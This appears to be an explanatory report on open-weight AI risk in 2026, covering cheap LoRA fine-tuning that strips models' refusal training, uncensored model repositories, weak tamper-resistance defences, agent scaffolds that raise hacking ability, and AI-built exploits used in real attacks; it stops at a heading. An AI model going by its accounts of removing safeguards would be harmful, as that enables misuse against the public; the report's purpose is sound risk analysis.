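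## Fine-tuning as a cheap and widely available step

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can also try to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, adjusting its weights so that its answers become more like those examples. Some people use fine-tuning to make a model more dangerous.

Fine-tuning can make a dangerous capability available in two ways, which people often confuse. It can stop a model from refusing to use a skill it already has, which costs very little. It can also add a skill the model lacks, which takes good examples, expertise and usually much more computing power.

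### How LoRA made fine-tuning cheap

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs much more memory than running the model does. The usual training method keeps two running averages for each weight it adjusts, which triples the memory needed, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so full fine-tuning would need at least 42 gigabytes.

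Hu and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, the adapted version is

W' = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. B could have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, but training only has to find the numbers in B and A:

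16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144

That is 0.39% of the numbers in W. The 16 is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. A low rank is often enough because adapting a model to a new task tends to require a fairly simple change.

On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of values trained by a factor of 10,000. It cut memory use by only a factor of three, because the original weights must stay in memory during training. The memory reduction comes from keeping running averages only for B and A. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), which describes LoRA as the standard approach for large models, this is enough to let one person fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

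The finished correction is a small file, called an adapter, that people can share separately from the model. They can also add BA to W permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. By 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023).

Fine-tuning with LoRA still requires fitting the whole model into memory, which takes 750 gigabytes for GLM-5.3 before any training begins. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Some of these authors work at Z.ai and the others at the safety organisation Concordia AI.

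### Removing refusals

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has acquired most of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" around them. If refusal training works this way too, a little further training can undo it and leave the model's knowledge intact.

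*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that in 2023, researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with LoRA to undo its safety training, using less than $200 of computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune.

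Newer models have not proved much harder to change. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five whose developers had tried to make their safeguards resistant to tampering. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with up to 40 settings for each kind. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It also tested general knowledge and reasoning, and ignored any result where tampering lowered the model's score on that test by more than a tenth.

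Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, did no better in a smaller set of tests.

The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without the limit, the settings that gave one Alibaba model its highest harmfulness score also cut its accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%. Such a model will comply with harmful requests, but its answers may not be much use to a criminal. Even the main results show only that a model complied convincingly, since nobody checked whether its instructions would work.

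Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than deliberate tampering did. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguards without knowing it, unless it retests them.

### Modified models on public repositories

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to fine-tune one, because someone else has already published one. Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. They argue that the connections between these groups matter more than what any one group can do alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

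10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that a search of Hugging Face found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had published 8,164 compressed copies, many small enough to run on a home computer. Three accounts published 52% of the copies.

Makers needed some understanding of a model's internal workings until software that automates the work appeared in late 2025. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

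*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al., 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The site had marked only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for all audiences. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but one had 20 million, so the typical figure is probably much lower.

These counts show how many modified models are available better than they show how dangerous those models are. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are far less capable than the largest open-weight models. Many modified models also still refuse some requests. In a study that 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

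10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could have harmless uses, and the largest category was general-purpose chatbots. A language model classified the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

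Some people have good reasons to want models that refuse fewer requests. Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in, and a security tester or a crime novelist may too.

### Adding a skill

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it by fine-tuning the larger version, with about 120 billion weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The staff imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

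They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then used some of OpenAI's best training methods to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the fine-tuned model no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model had scored zero because of its refusals, and the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. Training with a web browser and specialist data also helped. But the model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

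Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges, and its score on harder professional ones rose by less than the margin of error. It never broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had not been refusing these tasks, so fine-tuning could not help by removing refusals. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too early. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and training on hacking challenges did little to fix them.

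OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the threshold in either field.

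OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it stood to benefit from this result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their datasets were small and they gave the model only simple tools. Still, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

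The result is also specific to a model from 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 could complete AISI's simulated network attack, though not reliably. The two studies used different networks, so their results are not directly comparable, but open-weight models had clearly become much better at long hacking tasks. This skill came from the developers' training, so attackers did not have to add it. As open-weight models improve, a cheap change that removes refusals can therefore do more harm, even if adding new skills remains difficult.

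### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Because refusal training is so easy to undo, some researchers try to stop models from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some models and compared these with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

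The filter first searched for suspicious terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection. One version discarded all the rest. Another used a small language model to select which of the suspicious documents from the last part of training to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

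The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples. Defences that developers add after the main training had failed at least ten times sooner.

Even 10,000 steps take little computation. The researchers' own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Finding good text to train on may be harder for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection that, together with its accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to make. That collection contains only relatively harmless material related to biological threats, and a dangerous one would probably require rarer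 expertise.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone supplies to it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. An attacker could supply such passages with a search tool or a collection of scientific papers. Another defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped against this but failed when the researchers combined supplied passages with fine-tuning.

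Filtering individual tokens out of the training data may work better than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both methods on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering had a much weaker effect, equivalent to about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but the largest model was still tiny by current standards.

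OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, after filtering out some hazardous material and halving the amount of text in several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and the two did about equally well on biology. Halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so the comparison does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove everything on the subject.

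Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biological weapons, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software flaws cannot help a company repair them. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question.

### Training models to resist tampering

Other defences start with a finished model. Unlearning methods try to erase particular knowledge. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training to make the safeguards resistant to it.

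The developers of these methods often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the defences last several hundred steps at most when other researchers test them. The developers may not have searched hard enough for settings that break their own defences. Tse and colleagues cite unlearning methods that failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

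Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. One method, TAR, lowered a Llama model's worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But it also cut the model's score on general questions from about 45% to 18% before any attack, so few people would choose to use the resulting model.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With carefully chosen settings, one defence reduced an Alibaba model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its training data, but it would not stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards, because that person can train for longer.

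| Defence | How much further training it withstood | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Failed after as few as ten examples | Gomes |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps at most, in tests by other researchers | Casper and colleagues |
| Filtering out whole documents | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Filtering out individual tokens | About ten times as much as an unlearning method | Rathi and Radford |

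The studies used different models and attacks, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Developers can combine the methods. But filtering has to happen before or during the main training, so they can't apply it to capable models that people have already downloaded.

### Fine-tuning closed models

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model and hosts the result. Gomes argues that these services have the same weakness as open-weight models, as the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Gomes therefore thinks restricting open weights leaves the main problem unsolved. European rules don't solve it either, because they give a developer's duties only to people who modify a model significantly, and removing safeguards takes too little computation to count as a significant modification.

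Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect this kind of attack and cut off the customer. The provider can screen the customer's examples before training, add examples that reinforce the safeguards, and test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it.

Providers that screen only the uploaded data will probably miss some attacks, because customers can disguise harmful training data so that each example looks harmless. Casper and colleagues describe reliable detection as an unsolved problem.

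But the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can delete it if it later notices misuse. The customer never receives the weights, so someone who successfully attacks a fine-tuning service can't publish the model for thousands of others to copy. Closed models can be just as easy to change as open-weight ones, but the changed versions are much easier to contain.

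## Agent scaffolds that work with any model

Fine-tuning did little to fix gpt-oss's general weaknesses in long hacking tasks. A scaffold, or harness, can reduce some such weaknesses without changing the model's weights. Scaffolds are ordinary software, often free, and many work with models from any developer.

### The loop

A language model only turns text into more text, and the scaffold does everything else. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a calendar program that crashes on 29 February:

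1. The scaffold assembles a message containing the goal, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the work so far.
2. It sends the message to the model. The reply may include a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs the program on a test date.
3. The scaffold checks that its rules allow the command, runs it and captures the output.
4. It checks whether to stop, either because the program now passes its tests or because the budget has run out.
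5. If not, it adds the output to the record and starts again.

Simple scaffolds do little more than this. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes two that it uses. ReAct takes an action, shows the model the result and repeats. At each step, Triframe has several copies of the model propose actions and other copies rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one.

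Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the loop as mathematics. At step t, the scaffold builds a context from the goal g, the observations o so far and its stored memory μ, and the model M generates a reply y:

c_t = Context(g, o_1 … o_t, μ_t)

y_t ~ M(c_t)

The model appears only in the second line, so a user can exchange it for another and leave the rest of the program alone.

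**Memory.** A model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends the record of the job again with each call. A long job can outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Many scaffolds then replace older material with a summary. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, one of which, mini-SWE-agent, doesn't summarize. With one Alibaba model, the record overflowed on 11 of 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, compared with at most one in the other scaffolds. The other scaffolds also failed most of those 11 tasks, so the lack of summaries hurt mini-SWE-agent's results less than 11 overflows would suggest.

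**Tools** turn the model's text into actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. One general tool can be enough. For example, mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line.

In **verification**, the scaffold checks the result against something other than the model's own judgment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that this helps most when a task gives strong automatic feedback, as programming does through tests. Hacking often gives such feedback too, because an exploit either works or doesn't.

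*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the parts of one coding scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the score and tools added 3.3, but changing only the standing instructions lowered it by 2.3. The parts can also depend on each other. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a small model did better with both a running record of its work and a file of lessons from earlier attempts, but the record alone made no clear difference. An even smaller model delivered a result on 88% of new tasks with the final check and 73% without it.

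### Why checking matters in a long task

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, as many as in AISI's simulated network attack, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it completes them all is

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

Now suppose the scaffold detects every failure and retries the step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing all 32 becomes

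0.9975^32 ≈ 0.92

The same model now succeeds 92% of the time instead of 19%. Much of this gain depends on how many failures the check catches. If it catches only half, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time and the whole task succeeds 43% of the time.

One of several problems with assuming independence is that a model that fails a task often fails it again. If a model had an even chance of passing each task, about half of its results would change in a second run. When Liu and Han reran their agents on 45 hard programming tasks under the same conditions, typically only 13% of the results changed. In the extreme case, where a failed step always fails again, retrying doesn't help and the chance of success stays at 19%.

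Early mistakes can also spoil later steps. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, did not identify its solution as poor until the last step, and submitted it anyway. In other runs, the same model could query a function only a limited number of times and wasted most of those queries on a script that did not print the answers. No scaffold could restore those queries, and an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second try either.

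In other ways the calculation underestimates the attacker's chances. An agent may find a way around a step it can't do, and an attacker can start again on another network. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success.

### Replacing the model or the tools

A scaffold normally reaches its model through an API. Many developers and hosting companies accept requests in the same format, which includes a list of messages and descriptions of the tools, so a user can switch models in minutes by changing a web address, an access key and the model's name. Where formats differ, a compatibility layer translates between them. Liu and Han used one to run Anthropic's Claude Code with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compares three open-source scaffolds and finds that their designs are converging.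 One reuses another's catalogue of model providers.

The Model Context Protocol standardises how scaffolds connect to tools. Linking 10 scaffolds to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors without a standard, but takes 110 with one, because each scaffold and each tool needs only a single connector. A tool's connector, called a server, lists what the tool can do and what inputs it needs. The scaffold passes this list to the model as text, so any model that can follow the format can use the tool.

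Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a fund run by the Linux Foundation in December 2025. *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported 10,000 active servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported the protocol. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's release announcement.

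A model that is quick to swap into a scaffold may still work poorly with it. When a model's reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but the open-source scaffold OpenCode did not. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts with one Alibaba model ended at this limit, and all but one failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with that model, but it had the highest score of any scaffold with one of DeepSeek's models.

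Developers could also make their models harder to use in other scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, which outsiders can't easily copy. So far there is little sign that Claude depends on Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

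### How much scaffolds add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare scaffolds with other cheap improvements. They asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same benefit. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with C′ does without it, then

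compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Matching most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would take more than 5 times as much training compute, and matching some would take more than 20 times as much. For one agent scaffold, the figure was more than 10 times on a programming test, although the scaffold cost about 80 times as much to run as a simple prompt. The fine-tuning that some improvements required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. An improvement on one test is also much narrower than the benefit of ten times more training.

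AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software test by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap had since shrunk, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

Later comparisons put the same model in different scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) report large differences on programming tests, while METR found none. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on questions that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning.

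| Source | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, each in several scaffolds | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard scaffold and in Claude Code | 45.9% and 55.4% |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in METR's own scaffolds and in their developers' | No clear difference |
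| Starace | Five models in three scaffolds, harder questions | 6 to 28 points, depending on the model |
| Liu and Han | Seven models in three coding scaffolds | Usually small, but up to 14 points for some pairs |

Some of the differences are probably noise. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs of one agent varied by up to 6 points, and most comparisons run each agent only once. In their own tests on the hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered 13% of the results, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold did, while changing the model altered 26%.

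Starace published predictions before collecting the data, which makes the results harder to dismiss. But the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, and Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning. The other two scaffolds included a planning stage, which may have replaced some of the reasoning the models would normally do themselves. The 28-point difference is probably larger than what the same scaffolds would add in ordinary use.

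Performance tends to improve most when a scaffold that suits the task replaces a basic or unsuitable one. Finished products usually differ less, and the two free scaffolds in Liu and Han's study did about as well as Claude Code on average. A good scaffold for programming is therefore close to a commodity. Gundlach and colleagues report that the code for Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and warn that protecting scaffolds may matter as much as protecting weights. Anyone who could already download OpenCode probably gained little from that leak.

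Scaffolds affect cost as well as success. When Liu and Han tested scaffolds with one Z.ai model, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not detectably improve results. In the most extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about one-hundredth of the cost, though a scaffold built for one benchmark may do worse on other work.

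### Gains in hacking

Improving a scaffold can make a model better at hacking. AISI spent two weeks improving one for a leading model, with better instructions and a better command-line tool, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 points. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

A scaffold can also narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models. In May 2026, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared several open-weight models with Claude Opus at finding software flaws (*How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*). The open-weight models were behind on the harder programs, but a good scaffold closed most of the gap. The model also mattered, since GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout and differs from the weaker GLM-5 only in the later stages of its training.

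In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos reports using one open-source scaffold with several models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1, to find previously unknown flaws. Provos concludes that the ability to find such flaws lies in the scaffold as well as in the most advanced models.

### What a scaffold cannot supply

The security company Cloudflare also ran several models in one scaffold, and its results show a limit to Provos's argument. Other frontier models found many of the same flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but only Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a working attack.

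A scaffold can sometimes make up for a model's weakness by doing the work itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what people in short stories believe or want. The strong models could practise on 195 questions with known answers. The best scaffold raised the weak model's average score on four tests from 0.49 to 0.91, mostly by moving reasoning into ordinary code and enforcing the format of the answers.

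On one test, fixed rules were enough to find the answers, so the weak model had little left to do, but it made mistakes on the hardest questions, such as what one person thinks another believes about a third. The experiment still shows another way to pass on part of a strong model's ability. Someone could use a closed model briefly to write a scaffold, then run that scaffold with a weaker open-weight model. They would need examples with reliable answers, which may be hard to get for a dangerous task that few people have done.

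Newer models also do some of the work that scaffolds once did. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, give the example of step-by-step reasoning. Users first got it by adding an instruction to their prompts, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it without one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that the parts of a scaffold that compensate for a model's weaknesses will disappear in this way. The parts that organise long tasks should last, because any task that exceeds the context window needs some kind of scaffold.

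The evidence for a steady decline in the value of scaffolds is weak. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on them, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most on the harder questions. Davidson and colleagues had already noted that some improvements work only with sufficiently large models. A skill can also still spread after models stop needing a scaffold for it. If a developer trains the skill into an open-weight model, everyone who downloads the weights gets it.

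### Why a test of the bare model can understate the risk

A safety test measures a model together with the tester's scaffold, but an attacker may have a better scaffold and be willing to pay for longer runs. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI uses a simple scaffold and a low token limit so that it can compare models over several years. This is a sensible way to measure a trend, but AISI says it understates what the models can do.

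The choice of scaffold can change which model looks most capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models matched across different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the results ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. The paper recommends testing each model in several scaffolds. The best of those results is more useful than the average for estimating the greatest harm a model could do.

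Open-weight models make this problem worse, because their developers can't withdraw them when someone builds a better scaffold. A model that passes a safety test in January may fail it in June with the same weights and a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

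Nobody has established how large the buffer should be. A small improvement at each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of finishing it. If a scaffold raises the chance of completing each of 32 independent steps from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing them all rises from 3% to 19%. A tester who tries the weaker version ten times will probably see it fail every time.

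## From available parts to actual harm

By late 2026 anyone could download a model that writes exploits and a free scaffold to run it in, but this availability does not establish how much harm has been done. Tests show only capability, while incident reports may show that attackers use such tools. Damage, meaning what victims lose, is the hardest to measure because many victims keep quiet and few can tell which tools the attacker used.

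### Exploits from published fixes

A software update that fixes a flaw also shows where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't yet received the update is exposed until they do, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take rare expertise, so defenders usually had weeks. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) gives this example and cites a 2020 study of 25 flaws, 16 of which took attackers a month or more to exploit.

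Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's models without the safeguards used on its public models. They started with 18 patches for security flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour, while the typical patch took 19 days to reach users. No other model built more than two exploits. On 21 patches to the core of Windows, Mythos Preview again built eight exploits, and the other models built none. Microsoft had judged that attackers were unlikely, or less likely than usual, to exploit 14 of those 21 flaws. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of the 14.

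In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described a similar test by Epoch AI of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. Using only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, the model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening the attacker's web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Epoch AI allowed 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

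| Study | Model | Target | Working exploits | Computing cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | Firefox's JavaScript engine, run separately | 8 from 18 repairs | No figure |
| Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | Windows kernel | 8 from 21 repairs | About $2,000 |
| Ament and colleagues, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Whole Firefox browser | All 6 releases | About $1,000 |
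| Ament and colleagues, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Chrome | None | About $100,000 spent without success |

The two Firefox results are not directly comparable. Anthropic tested the JavaScript engine outside the browser, without the protections that normally surround it. GLM-5.3 had to get past those protections, and in the most recent versions it did so using another flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

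The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A newcomer would have to pay for some of that, while a group that attacks every new release would pay for it once and then spend about $1,000 per attack. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure against Chrome as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed. No provider refused or blocked any of the work, though the team had described it as a security exercise.

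Both studies end with a working exploit. A criminal would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues note. Their Windows exploits help only an attacker who can already run programs on the victim's computer, and the Firefox attack works only on people who visit the malicious page.

Models have kept improving on tests since then. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI reported on 1 December that two models had solved its hardest simulated attack, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. This is further evidence that models can carry out attacks, but evidence that people are using them to do so has to come from real incidents.

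### Attacks since September 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first clear account of such incidents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. It describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers combined scaffolds that security testers had written to check clients' defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission, so open-weight models alone can't explain the rise.

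*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that a scaffold called Artex attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it. The agents were faster and more thorough than people working by hand, and cost little to run in large numbers.

But the agency also found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools did only what a typical attacker could already do. The attacks were noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although the NCSC warned that later scaffolds might be stealthier. It judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The effects on victims still ranged from outages to attackers gaining access to their systems.

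The same month, the American security company CrowdStrike said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Many get by with older open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw. This is good evidence that a weak attacker can now delegate a whole stage of an attack, at least against a poorly defended target.

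Axios reported in August on an earlier case, in which researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The agents may have run on rented closed models, so the case doesn't show that the attackers needed open weights.

### How much damage

For most of the autumn, officials saw many more software flaws but no matching rise in attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the discovery of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming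 months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The statements are compatible because attacks that use AI could have risen steeply from a low starting point, and some of them probably replaced attacks people would otherwise have carried out by hand. Organisations can also take weeks to notice a break-in.

The best evidence on the total number of breaches is a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, published at the end of November. The companies reported increases of 30% to 100% and blamed AI for making vulnerabilities easier to find (Kobie, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, 2026). Some were so busy that they refused new clients. The Israeli company Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, when a client in Asia reported a breach (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away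 Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

A rise of that size is probably real, but the survey is a poor measure of how much AI contributed to it. Sixteen companies is a small sample, and they see only the victims who call them. A victim turned away by one company may call another and be counted twice. The companies also sell protection against the threat they describe. Above all, a count of breaches doesn't show how many would have happened without AI, or how much each one cost.

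Governments have begun to blame AI for particular attacks too. Kobie mentions statements by the British prime minister about an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and by the Canadian government about attacks on its digital infrastructure. Even if these statements are accurate, they don't show how much of the damage AI caused, because the attackers might have succeeded without it.

### The PHP flaws of October

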